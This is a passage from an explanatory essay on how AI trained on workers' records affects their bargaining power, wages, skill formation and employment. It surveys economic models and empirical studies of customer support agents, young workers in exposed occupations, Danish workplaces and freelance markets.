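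Another simplification is that a worker who fails to reach an agreement earns nothing. If another employer would pay her x, her wage becomes

w = x + (100 − α − x) ÷ 2

as long as she stays. With an outside offer of 30, she would earn 65 without the AI and 35 with it. The offer makes her better off in both cases, but the AI still costs her 30. With an offer of 80, she would earn 90 without the AI. With it, she would leave and earn 80, so she would lose only 10. A good alternative can therefore protect a worker from most of the loss, but only while other employers lack a similar AI. If her employer sold the model to its competitors, their offers would probably fall too.

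Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that joint bargaining could divide a union, because skilled and less skilled workers' data can differ greatly in value. Suppose one worker produces 140 and the other 60, and they would earn 70 and 30 without AI. An AI that can do 60% of what the better worker does would produce 84, more than the weaker worker. Using it in the weaker worker's post would raise the later output of the two posts to 224, of which the two workers would get 112. An equal split would pay each of them 56, less than the 64 the better worker could earn by owning and selling her records alone. A split of 72 and 40 would leave both better off than without AI, but they would still have to agree on it, and the weaker worker has little bargaining power because she would earn nothing if they bargained separately.

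The calculation also assumes that the group controls the only useful records. But an employer may be able to buy a model that learned from published work or from experts whom Mercor or Surge recruited. If that model could produce 40 in an unfilled post, joint bargaining would raise the later wage only to (100 − 40) ÷ 2, or 30. A union has the most to bargain with when the knowledge is specific to the workplace, like the claims handler's list of dishonest garages.

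### Do people really withhold?

The evidence so far comes mainly from surveys. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes an experiment in the March 2026 version of a paper by Cullen and colleagues. The researchers showed 971 people recruited on Prolific one of two videos about AI. Only one video explained that AI can learn from records of how people work, including the participants' own survey answers. The researchers then offered participants a $10 bonus for permission to use the data they had already provided. Of those who had seen the explanation, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. Those who had seen it were also less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing pay.

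With almost 500 people in each group, the gap of 16 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Participants who refused the bonus also gave up real money, rather than just answering a hypothetical question. Even so, 59% of those who had seen the explanation accepted it. Most people who answer surveys do it as a side job, and refusing a researcher is much easier than refusing an employer. The experiment shows that the information changes behaviour, but not exactly why, because some participants may have refused out of concern for their privacy or dislike of AI rather than to protect later pay.

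In an earlier survey, Cullen and colleagues asked 1,039 full-time American workers about their main jobs in early 2025. More than 80% said they knew more about areas such as dealing with clients than their employer had documented. About 60% said their personal messages contained information relevant to their work, and a similar share said the same of their personal chatbot histories. These workers have knowledge they could withhold, and some of it is in personal accounts that their employer can't access.

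People in that survey who learned how AI uses workplace data became less willing to share it. An index of five kinds of refusal, including refusing to document their work or accept more monitoring, rose by 35%. But only one of the five differences was statistically significant on its own, and the survey recorded only what people said they would do. The effect on whether they would work more slowly or avoid monitored systems could have been due to chance.

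The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid for a 100-minute survey to train an AI that could answer in their place. Those who had seen the explanation asked for about $13 more than the others. When the researchers said they might use someone else's data if the price was too high, the difference fell to about $4. The estimates are imprecise, but this is the pattern to expect if workers know a colleague could undercut them.

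Only workers who had seen the explanation were asked which policy they preferred. Roughly two thirds liked owning and selling their data individually, while 46% liked joint ownership and about 17% opposed it. Most therefore favoured the policy that helps them less in the model. They might have reasons that aren't in the model, such as distrust of how a group would divide the money, or a wish to decide for themselves whether to refuse.

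### Letting an AI use a skill

An employer can also capture expertise as an agent skill, a set of instructions, examples and other files that an AI system consults when it does a certain kind of task. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources to handle a realistic problem from their field. One task was to negotiate a renewal with a customer who wanted a larger discount than the salesperson could approve. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, and discussed it with two simulated coworkers. A language model then turned their written answers and discussions into a draft skill, which they could correct.

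Half the participants then decided whether AI systems in an organisation could reuse their material, while the others decided whether human professionals could. Of the 30 people asked about AI, 23 (76.7%) agreed, compared with 30 of the 31 (96.8%) asked about humans. The sample was small, and if one more person had agreed to AI reuse, the difference would have just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, the result points in the same direction as the $10 experiment, and it concerns professional judgement instead of survey answers.

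Among those who agreed to AI reuse, about 87% released their solution and the same share released their reasoning, but only 65% released their conversations. Some considered conversations too personal or too easy to misread out of context. People were similarly reluctant to let other professionals see their conversations, so the reluctance doesn't seem specific to AI.

Participants expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them by sharing with AI than by sharing with humans. They rated this loss at 4.07 on a seven-point scale for AI and 3.10 for humans. Five people in the AI group mentioned being replaced, compared with one in the other group. Helping others was a common reason to share with human colleagues but a less common reason to share with AI.

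The study's participants also rated what would make them more willing to contribute, on a scale where 4 meant no change. The AI group's average rating was 6.03 for being able to review, correct, restrict or withdraw their material, and 6.07 for getting credit when someone reused it. Both ratings were higher than in the group sharing with humans. Some participants wanted to remain anonymous, so credit would not always mean publishing a name. Several also wanted a guarantee that the AI would not replace them or help to evaluate them, which would be a version of the commitment that the firm in the economic model can't make.

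Song and colleagues think their study may overstate how willing people would be at work. Participants received $10 for an hour in a simulation and could refuse without consequences, while an employer may expect cooperation or collect the data automatically. The study's description of AI reuse also didn't distinguish between an AI that reads a skill file and one that trains on it. That difference matters to the participant who wanted permission that "can be revoked at any time." An employer can delete a skill file when its author withdraws consent. Removing what a trained model has learned from one person's records is much harder, so a worker who agrees to training may not be able to undo it.

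## Do workers train their own replacement across a whole economy?

An AI trained on one insurer's records can lower a claims handler's pay there, but she could still do well if other employers wanted her. Demand for her elsewhere depends on what happens when workers across the economy produce such records at the same time. Two economic models from 2026 both start from the fact that people generate training data by doing their jobs. In one, machines can end up doing nearly every task while wages stop rising, whereas in the other, workers remain valuable because AI keeps needing their data.

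### When data-poor tasks catch up

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, divide all work into tasks that either people or machines can do. Machines include the computers that run AI. Total output is

Y = (∫ y_i^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y_i is the output of task i, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. If a task becomes 10% more expensive relative to the rest, buyers cut their relative use of it by about 7% when σ is 0.8, and by about 25% when σ is 3.

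A machine's productivity at task i is

f_i × D_i^η

D_i is the stock of data about the task, and f_i is how useful that data is. The exponent η, between 0 and 1, sets the returns to data. With η at 0.5, four times as much data doubles a machine's productivity. Every unit of output adds to the data, whether a person or a machine produces it, and data never goes out of date. People's productivity and the numbers of workers and machines stay the same. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

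The long-run result depends on whether tasks with little data catch up with the others. Firms assign machines to automated tasks in proportion to productivity^(σ−1), so each task's output is proportional to productivity^σ. Since productivity depends on D^η, new data arrives in proportion to D^(ση). If σ is below 1/η, tasks with less data gain it faster in percentage terms and the gap narrows, while if σ is above 1/η, the gap widens.

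Suppose η = 0.5, which puts the line at σ = 2, and machines do two tasks, A and B. A has four times as much data as B, and the data is equally useful for both.

| Task A relative to task B | σ = 0.8 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine productivity | 2 | 2 |
| Machines assigned | 0.87 | 4 |
| Output, and so new data | 1.74 | 8 |
| The fourfold lead in data | shrinks | grows |

When σ is 0.8, buyers need both tasks, so firms put extra machines on the task machines do worse. When σ is 3, buyers switch to whatever machines do best, and firms move their machines there too.

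### What happens to wages

A worker doing the task next in line for automation can't earn more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. That cost is the value of an hour of machine time divided by how much of the task a machine completes in an hour.

With σ at 0.8, machine productivity eventually grows at about the same rate in every task. When an hour of machine time becomes twice as valuable, a machine also does twice as much of the next task in an hour, so the cost of automating that task stays the same and wages stop rising, even as machines keep getting more productive. Machines also keep improving at the next task while people do not, until firms find machines cheaper there too, so in the long run people do almost none of the tasks.

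With σ at 3, machine time becomes very valuable in the leading tasks, while machine productivity in other tasks lags behind. If the value of an hour of machine time rises fivefold but productivity at the next task only doubles, automating that task costs 2.5 times as much. Machines therefore stay in a limited set of tasks, and firms may even return some of those tasks to people. The higher cost of automation allows wages to grow without limit, although capital's share of total income still approaches 100%.

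Economists often expect workers to benefit when tasks complement one another, because better machines in one task raise demand for people in the others. Here, the work people do to meet that demand also produces the data that machines lack, so workers end up training their own replacements.

For wages to rise, tasks must also differ enough in how useful their data is. The required σ may be high. Farboodi and colleagues set η at 0.2 in their simulations, which puts the threshold at σ = 5. They chose these values for illustration and didn't estimate them, so we can't use the model to determine whether a real economy is above or below the threshold.

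### Spillovers between tasks

A model trained to write emails may also get better at advertising copy, but the analysis so far has assumed that data about one task is useless for any other. Suppose instead that, in the example with σ at 3, 1% of A's data is also useful for B. The data available for B then never falls below 1% of A's, so machine productivity at B never falls below a tenth of its level at A (√0.01). Because the gap is now limited, firms eventually automate B as well.

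Farboodi and colleagues prove that full automation follows for any σ and η if data can pass from every task to every other, directly or through other tasks. The customer support training described earlier is a small example of data passing between tasks, because it also raised a model's score on other kinds of task. That result doesn't show that such chains extend to nursing or courtroom work.

If spillovers are uneven, some sectors automate long before the rest. If σ is 3 and machines become eight times as productive in software, the productivity they need before firms elsewhere use them rises fourfold. Fast progress in coding could therefore delay automation in other sectors for a while, because computing power earns more in software.

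### Why the last tasks go slowly

Even where full automation is certain, the model approaches it slowly. Without spillovers, and with σ below 1/η, the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η))

where t is time. With η at 0.5, this is 1/t, so each halving of the share takes twice as long as the one before. With η at 0.2, it takes 16 times as long. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but extra data helps less and less, and firms have better uses for the machine time. Everyone still has a job in this model, because workers crowd into the tasks that are left.

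Automation finishes slowly in the model because the stock of machines is fixed. When Farboodi and colleagues let people invest in more machines, data and machines reinforce each other so strongly that output becomes infinite within a finite time, though wages still stagnate. Real output can't become infinite, but the result suggests that building data centres rapidly could make automation much faster than the formula implies.

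In the model, hiring experts to make training data is a temporary "cold start". Suppose a machine can't do a task until f × D^η exceeds a fixed hurdle C, where D is the amount of data. With η at 0.5 and C/f at 100, it needs more than 10,000 units of data, and someone has to supply them. After that, ordinary use of the machine generates the data. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that people could keep an advantage in new tasks, where data is scarce. That would sustain demand for experts only if new tasks appeared quickly and data from older tasks helped little with them.

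### Evidence that exposed workers gained

Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Labor, Despite AI*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, partly from American tax records. They linked workers' earnings to a government survey that asked firms about AI, and focused on about 900 firms that adopted it in 2021 or 2022. Within each firm, they compared workers in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI with their coworkers. After adoption, the exposed workers' earnings grew 2% to 3% faster.

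The average obscures losses at firms that shrank their workforce after adopting AI, where exposed workers fared worse by 5.7 to 7.3 log points, or about 5.5% to 7%. Only 6% of adopters reported a decrease in employment because of AI, while about 11% reported an increase and 83% reported no change.

The earnings data ends in 2023, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of chatbots, which few firms had adopted before 2023, or of agents. The measure of exposure is also odd. It compares the tasks in each occupation with descriptions of AI work on people's CVs, and it gives farmers the third-highest score and insurance underwriters a score of zero. It may partly identify people who can build or run AI systems, whose pay we would expect to rise. The gains were also larger in occupations where firms did their own AI research, such as aerospace and electrical engineering. Chequer and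 colleagues take this as evidence that AI needs data and skills from inside the firm, but a shortage of engineers could also explain it.

In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages fall for workers who compete with AI and grow faster than GDP for those who build AI and work alongside it. An expert who sells training data may belong to both groups, since she helps build a system that may later compete with her.

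### A model in which workers supply the data

In Chequer and colleagues' own model, each worker has some skills that AI can learn and some that it can't. The firm gathers data about the first kind while she works. It can then let AI do that part of the job while she concentrates on the rest, which produces

(h^ρ + d^ρ)^(1/ρ)

before the cost of the AI. Here h is the skill that AI can't learn, d is the data, and ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and below 1 each makes the other more valuable. If the firm dismisses her, it produces only d, again before costs.

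Suppose each kind of skill is worth 1, the firm has captured everything it can (d = 1), AI costs take 40% of output, and ρ is 0.5, close to the estimated 0.48.

| Output after AI costs | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker without AI | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Worker with AI | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| AI without the worker | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If she receives 60% of output and ρ is 0.5, the firm keeps 0.96 by combining her work with AI and 0.6 by dismissing her. If ρ is 1, it keeps 0.48 with her and 0.6 without her, so it dismisses her. This calculation leaves out later profits, but it shows that a change in ρ alone can reverse the firm's decision.

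Chequer and colleagues simulated large changes over the next 20 years and calculated where the economy would settle.

| Change | Long-run unemployment | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | – |
| Ninefold rise in the share of skills AI can learn | 6.3% | +10% |
| AI becomes 90% cheaper to run | 4.4% | +47% |
| Both of these | 5.0% | +59% |
| Data goes out of date 90% more slowly | 6.2% | −1.5% |
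| Data and skill become perfect substitutes | 5.6% | +89% |
| Perfect substitutes, and the ninefold rise | 14.8% | +93% |

As long as ρ stays at its estimated value, unemployment never exceeds 6.5%, because workers retrain and remain useful in production and as sources of data. In the last case, average wages nearly double, but about one in seven people who want a job can't find one.

Some workers lose their jobs to AI in every case, so Chequer and colleagues also calculated the best size for an insurance fund. A 0.74% tax on firms' profits and data sales would fund a payment of about $120,000 to a worker whose job a firm had fully automated, though they assume the fund would reach only one in ten such workers. For someone about to start a career, the fund would be worth as much as a 0.7% rise in lifetime consumption.

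### Does AI still need workers' data?

Chequer and colleagues assume that AI tends to collapse when it trains on its own output and "certainly won't improve". This is wrong as a general claim, because models can improve by training on their own output when there is a reliable way to check it, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go.

The premise underlies the model's assumptions that a firm's data about a job stops growing once it dismisses the worker, and that the AI can never do the automatable part of the job better than she did. Neither assumption holds in fields where a computer can check the answers. If synthetic data let the AI do that part nine times as well as she did, and ρ were 0.5, the worker and the AI would together produce 9.6 after costs, and the AI alone would produce 5.4. She would still add 4.2, more than the 2.0 she produced before AI, but a 60% share of output would pay her 5.76. The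 firm would therefore dismiss her unless she accepted less than 44% of output.

The optimistic result could therefore hold without the premise, as long as people's remaining skills are hard to replace. That makes ρ the most important number in the model. Chequer and colleagues estimated it mainly from changes in the earnings of exposed workers in 2021, before the systems that now worry those workers existed.

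The two models also differ on whether AI produces useful data when it does the work. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, a machine's output adds as much data as a person's. This is plausible for a self-driving car, which can record what happens on each trip. In Chequer and colleagues' model, learning stops when the last person leaves the job. That is more plausible for legal advice, where a file of AI-written memos might contain no evidence of which ones were right. Which model fits an occupation better depends largely on how easily someone can check the results.

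### Learning from the best experts

Where AI keeps needing human judgement, new experts will have to replace today's as they retire. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models a workforce in which everyone is a novice for one period and an expert for the next. Novices do routine tasks for an expert and absorb that expert's tacit knowledge, becoming exactly as skilled. Each expert needs several novices to produce anything, so only the best experts can afford to hire them.

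If each of these experts hires four novices, the top quarter of experts train the entire next generation. Output then grows in the long run by a factor per generation of

n^θ

where n is the number of novices per working expert, and θ, between 0 and 1, is higher when exceptional experts are more common. With n at 4 and θ at 0.5, output doubles every generation. If machines take over one novice's tasks, n falls to 3 and the factor drops to 1.73.

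The displaced novices all find work with less skilled experts, who can now afford to produce, so the top third of experts train the next generation instead of the top quarter. By Ide's formulas, if a machine is 50% more productive than the novice it replaces, output at first jumps by 73%, before subtracting the cost of the machines. But knowledge then spreads more slowly, and four generations later output is about 3% lower than it would have been without the machines.

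A novice would gain so much from working for a top expert that she might be willing to pay to do it. But she has no savings, and she can't borrow against knowledge that a lender can't verify or repossess, so the most she can offer is to work for free. The expert therefore doesn't receive the full value of training her and may replace her with a machine even when that leaves society worse off.

Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it saves an expert enough supervision time to run two projects with three novices each, n rises to 6 and the growth factor to 2.45. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but says there is little direct evidence on which experts young workers now learn from. The assumption that they learn from experienced colleagues has more support. Ide cites a study of engineers at a large company, in which younger engineers who worked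 in the same place as senior colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

In Ide's model, a novice can inherit an expert's knowledge only through a mentor. A system trained on the judgements of the best doctors could in principle teach thousands of beginners, which would reduce the effect of losing a mentor, but only if beginners learned from the system instead of just accepting its answers.

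### The AI skill trap

*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models what happens if workers mostly accept AI's answers. Workers choose how much of each task to delegate. Delegating improves today's result, especially for beginners, but a worker who delegates everything learns only a quarter as fast. Her knowledge also goes out of date, so she has to keep learning to maintain her skill. In Cai's units, a beginner's skill starts at 13.5 and would approach 29.6 over a long career without AI, but it levels off at about 16.4 if she delegates everything. Below a tipping point of around 25.5, AI remains attractive enough to keep her from building the skill she would need to work without it.

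Her choice also affects everyone else, because the AI learns from records of what workers do. The information in one recorded decision is proportional to

[L / (H + L)]² if she makes it herself, or [a / (H + Q + a)]² if she delegates it

H is her existing skill, L is what she learns from doing the task, Q is the quality of the shared data, and a is what the AI discovers for itself. For a beginner, Cai's figures are H = 13.5, L = 1, Q = 34.5 and a = 0.08. With these values, a decision she makes herself adds roughly 1,700 times as much information as one she delegates, because the delegated decision mostly repeats what the AI already had.

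If all new workers start as beginners, they delegate so much that 88% of work goes to AI in the long run. Average skill falls from 25.4 to 16.8, and the quality of the shared data drops by nearly half. AI that processed data 20 times as efficiently would barely change this, since it can't extract information that nobody recorded. Cai calculates that the best policy would cut delegation to 39% and eventually raise welfare by about 12%. But the output lost while workers rebuild their skills would reduce the overall gain to about 0.3%, and a low-skill group would still remain.

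The estimate of how much delegation slows learning is shaky. In one of the experiments behind it, high-school students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT learned 83% as much as others over a month. Cai compounds that figure over 12 months to get 11% for a year, which assumes that the students would never adapt. When the researchers stopped ChatGPT from giving direct answers, the loss disappeared. An observational study of doctors found that after they had used AI for some patients for three months, the share of their colonoscopies without AI that detected growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

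Cai accepts that the argument is weaker where results are easy to check, so it applies mainly to work such as clinical assessment or legal analysis. Even there, workers in the model receive nothing for the information they add. This leaves out a possible remedy, since a developer can pay experts to work unaided and train on the results. Such data would be worth more if AI-assisted records became less useful.

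### Who pays for practice?

Employers could also make sure that workers still do some tasks themselves. Shell, for example, requires employees early in their careers to frame a problem before using AI. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, ask when an employer would find this worthwhile. In their model, the AI outperforms the worker but sometimes fails, and she then has to take over. Involving her in more of the work lowers output today but keeps her in practice. Her skill holds steady if her level of involvement, from 0 to 1, is

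g / (kπ + g)

Here π is the chance that the AI fails, g is how fast unused skill fades, and k is how fast practice builds it. With illustrative values of 0.3 for g and 0.5 for k, her involvement must be 60% if the AI fails 40% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. As AI becomes more reliable, keeping her in practice takes more of her time, and the employer has less reason to pay for it.

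If workers can't leave, the employer gives the most practice to the least skilled, who cost the least to bring up to a useful level. If they can leave, part of the benefit goes to their next employer. When workers give little attention to what a job would teach them, this loss weakens the employer's incentive to provide practice, and it provides no more than before and usually less. When workers give this close attention, employers may compete by offering practice, but they tend to offer it to people whose skills are already close to the AI's level, which would do little for beginners.

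Singh and colleagues also describe two otherwise identical firms, only one of which keeps its workers in practice. Some of the trained workers later move to the second firm, which earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47) because it benefits from skills it didn't pay to build. The result assumes that both firms pay the same wage for the same skill.

Developers who buy expert data are in much the same position as the second firm, because they recruit experienced professionals, usually after other employers have paid for much of their training. If hospitals and law firms give beginners less practice, developers will eventually have fewer experienced people to recruit, and those people may be able to charge more.

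## What has happened so far to the workers models learned from?

In theory, recorded knowledge can raise or lower the pay of the people it came from. Economists now have some data on what has happened in practice. Most of it doesn't show whose work trained which model, though the data from customer support does.

### An assistant trained on the best agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. An AI company had trained a version of OpenAI's GPT on past chats, labeled with how long each chat took and whether the agent solved the problem. The labels also identified the top performers, so that the model would learn to write as they did. The resulting assistant suggested replies,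 which agents could use, edit or ignore.

The software company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and few training sessions. Agents on the same team therefore started in different months, and the researchers compared them with this equation:

y_it = δ_t + α_i + β × AI_it + γ × X_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of problems agent i solved per hour in month t. δ_t captures whatever affected all agents that month, such as tax season, and α_i captures lasting differences between agents. X_it is the agent's time in the job, AI_it is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, and ε_it is chance. β is the effect of the assistant, as long as nothing else changed for agents when they got it.

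The estimate of β was 0.30, meaning that agents solved 0.30 more problems an hour with the assistant. They had averaged 1.97 before, so productivity rose by about 15%. Without the terms for individual agents and their experience, the estimated increase was 24%, partly because the agents who got the assistant were already better.

With the assistant, agents in the lowest fifth by past performance solved 36% more problems an hour. Those in the top fifth solved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

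Some of the best agents' skill probably passed to the others. Strong and weak agents' chats became more alike, and the weaker agents changed their writing more. The similarity score rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means the same meaning. When the software failed for a few minutes or hours, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than before they first used it. But part of the gain may have come from GPT's fluent English and the assistant's links to technical documents, rather than from the top agents' chats.

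In a field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI help improved agents' interactions with customers but didn't resolve more of the customers' problems, and that it disrupted the work of top performers. The overall gain in productivity may therefore depend on the workplace, but the best agents benefited little in both companies.

### The best agents' pay

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on individual pay. Managers told them that performance bonuses made up an estimated 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, and that some agents had probably earned more after getting the assistant. The managers also said that companies commonly raise bonus targets when too many agents meet them.

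Higher targets could cut a top agent's pay even if she works as well as before. Suppose a company pays a bonus worth 30% of take-home pay to anyone who solves at least 2.5 problems an hour. An agent who solves 2.7 gets it. The assistant then helps so many of her colleagues reach 2.5 that the company raises the target by 15%, to almost 2.9, and she loses her bonus.

Her bargaining position may weaken too. In the bargaining model described earlier, an AI can lower a worker's wage by helping a less skilled person do her job, and this assistant made beginners much better replacements. The researchers calculated that the company could handle the same number of questions with about 12% fewer working hours, although better service might lead customers to ask more. They couldn't observe what happened to hiring.

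The top agents gradually followed the assistant's suggestions more often, even though the quality of their chats had slipped. If they write fewer original answers, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from. The researchers found no sign that this had harmed the assistant yet, but suggested that companies might need to pay workers for helping to train it.

In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) distinguish "expertise-leveling" technology from technology that automates work. The assistant is expertise-leveling, because it narrowed the gap between agents and left them in charge of the conversation. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers, because it generates demand for new expertise instead of turning existing expertise into a commodity.

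### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on employment comes from ADP, which processes payrolls for American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

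Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). This gap was 15% in July 2025.

There is no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers show no gap like the one among young workers, which arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Base pay shows no similar gap, although the team's summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), notes that base pay excludes bonuses and shares.

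Few of these young workers can have supplied much of what the models learned. A 23-year-old accountant has published little and left few records of her work. Her older colleagues have left far more, and their employment has held up. If AI is responsible for the gap, the main losers so far are the people who would have learned the work next. The team suggests that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge from experience. Consistent with this, employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on written knowledge and grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

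The team also looked at data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but not in those where users mostly worked on tasks with Claude. This is evidence that AI is a cause, because a general slump in hiring wouldn't obviously affect the first group of occupations and not the second.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which other factors the comparison accounts for. These estimates compare employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms that have been in the data since 2018.

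| Taken into account | Difference in growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The last estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for education halves the gap. This may be because graduates are having trouble finding work for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at the work graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

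Exposed and less exposed occupations also followed different trends before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out that exposure to AI is correlated with sensitivity to the wider economy, so a downturn could look like displacement by AI. The ADP team replied to one version of this objection in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), arguing that interest rates don't explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. The gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, which makes interest rates a less likely cause but doesn't rule out other changes in the economy.

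### The Danish records

If chatbots were replacing beginners, we would expect firms that use them to hire fewer beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for this drop in hiring in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, journalism and law. They linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

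Chatbot users' earnings and hours changed by almost the same amount as those of comparable non-users. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users, and none of the 11 occupations studied showed a significant effect.

Early-career employment in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but the firms that adopted chatbots were not responsible for the decline. Their total employment and hiring of young people followed the same course as at other firms. The American tax records described earlier similarly show no average earnings loss for exposed workers at firms that adopted AI, though that data ends in 2023. These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation of the American gap, that firms buy a chatbot and stop hiring juniors.

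AI could still have contributed in ways that comparing firms can't detect. Suppose small businesses start using ChatGPT to write their own advertisements. Two advertising agencies might both lose clients and stop hiring juniors, even if only one uses chatbots, and comparing them would show no effect. Firms might also delay hiring because they expect to use AI later. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen mention problems like these with studies that compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't.

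The Danish records also end before AI agents came into wide use. An update covering 2025 and 2026 would show whether the result still holds.

Work did change at the Danish workplaces. About 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools reported entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% where employers did nothing. Chatbot users were also more likely to have moved to another occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other workers, but chatbots may not have caused the difference, because people often change occupation for better pay.

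### Freelance writers and translators

Freelancers tend to feel a change in demand sooner than employees, since a client can just stop posting jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which Google Translate reduced freelance translators' earnings before ChatGPT existed. Prices didn't change much, which suggests that the translators sold less work. After ChatGPT came out, freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less on average, although some found new work in services that complement AI.

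Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, cites research in which demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%. Demand fell most for short jobs, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). In fields that complement AI, such as machine-learning programming, skilled freelancers got more work and beginners got less.

*From Producing to Validating* (2026) reports that experienced, top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations did no better than the rest, and mentions tentative evidence that they were hit hardest. In the ADP data, by contrast, experienced employees did well. One possible reason for the difference is that an employee's experience includes knowing the firm's customers, systems and people, while a client who buys a finished article pays for much less of that knowledge.

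The most recent figures come from OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as all postings between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. The paper also compares each of 63 categories of work by its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 and its share of Upwork postings in early 2023. In 43 categories the results fit substitution, meaning that the category either had a larger share of ChatGPT use than of Upwork postings and lost share on Upwork, or had a smaller share and gained. About half the categories would fit by chance.

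The calculation has a flaw that probably biases the result against this finding. Each category's ChatGPT use and its growth on Upwork are both measured relative to the same early figure for Upwork postings. If that figure was too low, both would look too high, which would make ChatGPT use and growth appear to rise together, the opposite of what Chin and colleagues found.

The other 20 categories don't fit the pattern. Web development has lately lost more share than any other category, yet it accounts for only about 0.5% of ChatGPT conversations. Clients may be using specialised coding tools instead, which a count of ChatGPT conversations would miss. Chin and colleagues also report that AI-related postings have budgets about 52% larger than other postings in the same line of work. They call their evidence descriptive, and Upwork and OpenAI both benefit if clients believe AI makes freelance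 work more valuable.

Even freelancers who keep their clients may earn less. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, most of whom used generative AI. The freelancers said that once clients use the same tools, they base the price on the faster working time. If a $100 job that took five hours now takes two, and the client still pays $20 an hour, the freelancer gets $40 and would need two and a half times as many jobs to earn what she did before.

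### What firms spend on freelancers and on AI

Stevens studied the buyers, using spending records from Ramp, an expense-management company where Stevens works. The data covers firms that paid for work through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022. These sites' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

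Stevens grouped firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers before ChatGPT, to see whether the same firms were replacing freelancers with AI. The firms that had relied on freelancers most cut the freelance share by 15 percentage points more than those that had relied on them least, and raised the AI share by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that they spent $0.03 more on AI for each $1 less on freelancers, although dividing the two changes gives about $0.05. The estimate for a middle group was $0.30.

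Some of the fall in freelance spending would probably have happened without AI. A firm spending heavily on freelancers in a given quarter is often in the middle of a project, and its spending drops when the project ends. Stevens chose and ranked the firms by their spending in early 2022, so the top group would include many such firms. As Stevens acknowledges, the top group's freelance spending had also been significantly higher in late 2021, before ChatGPT, so it may already have been falling.

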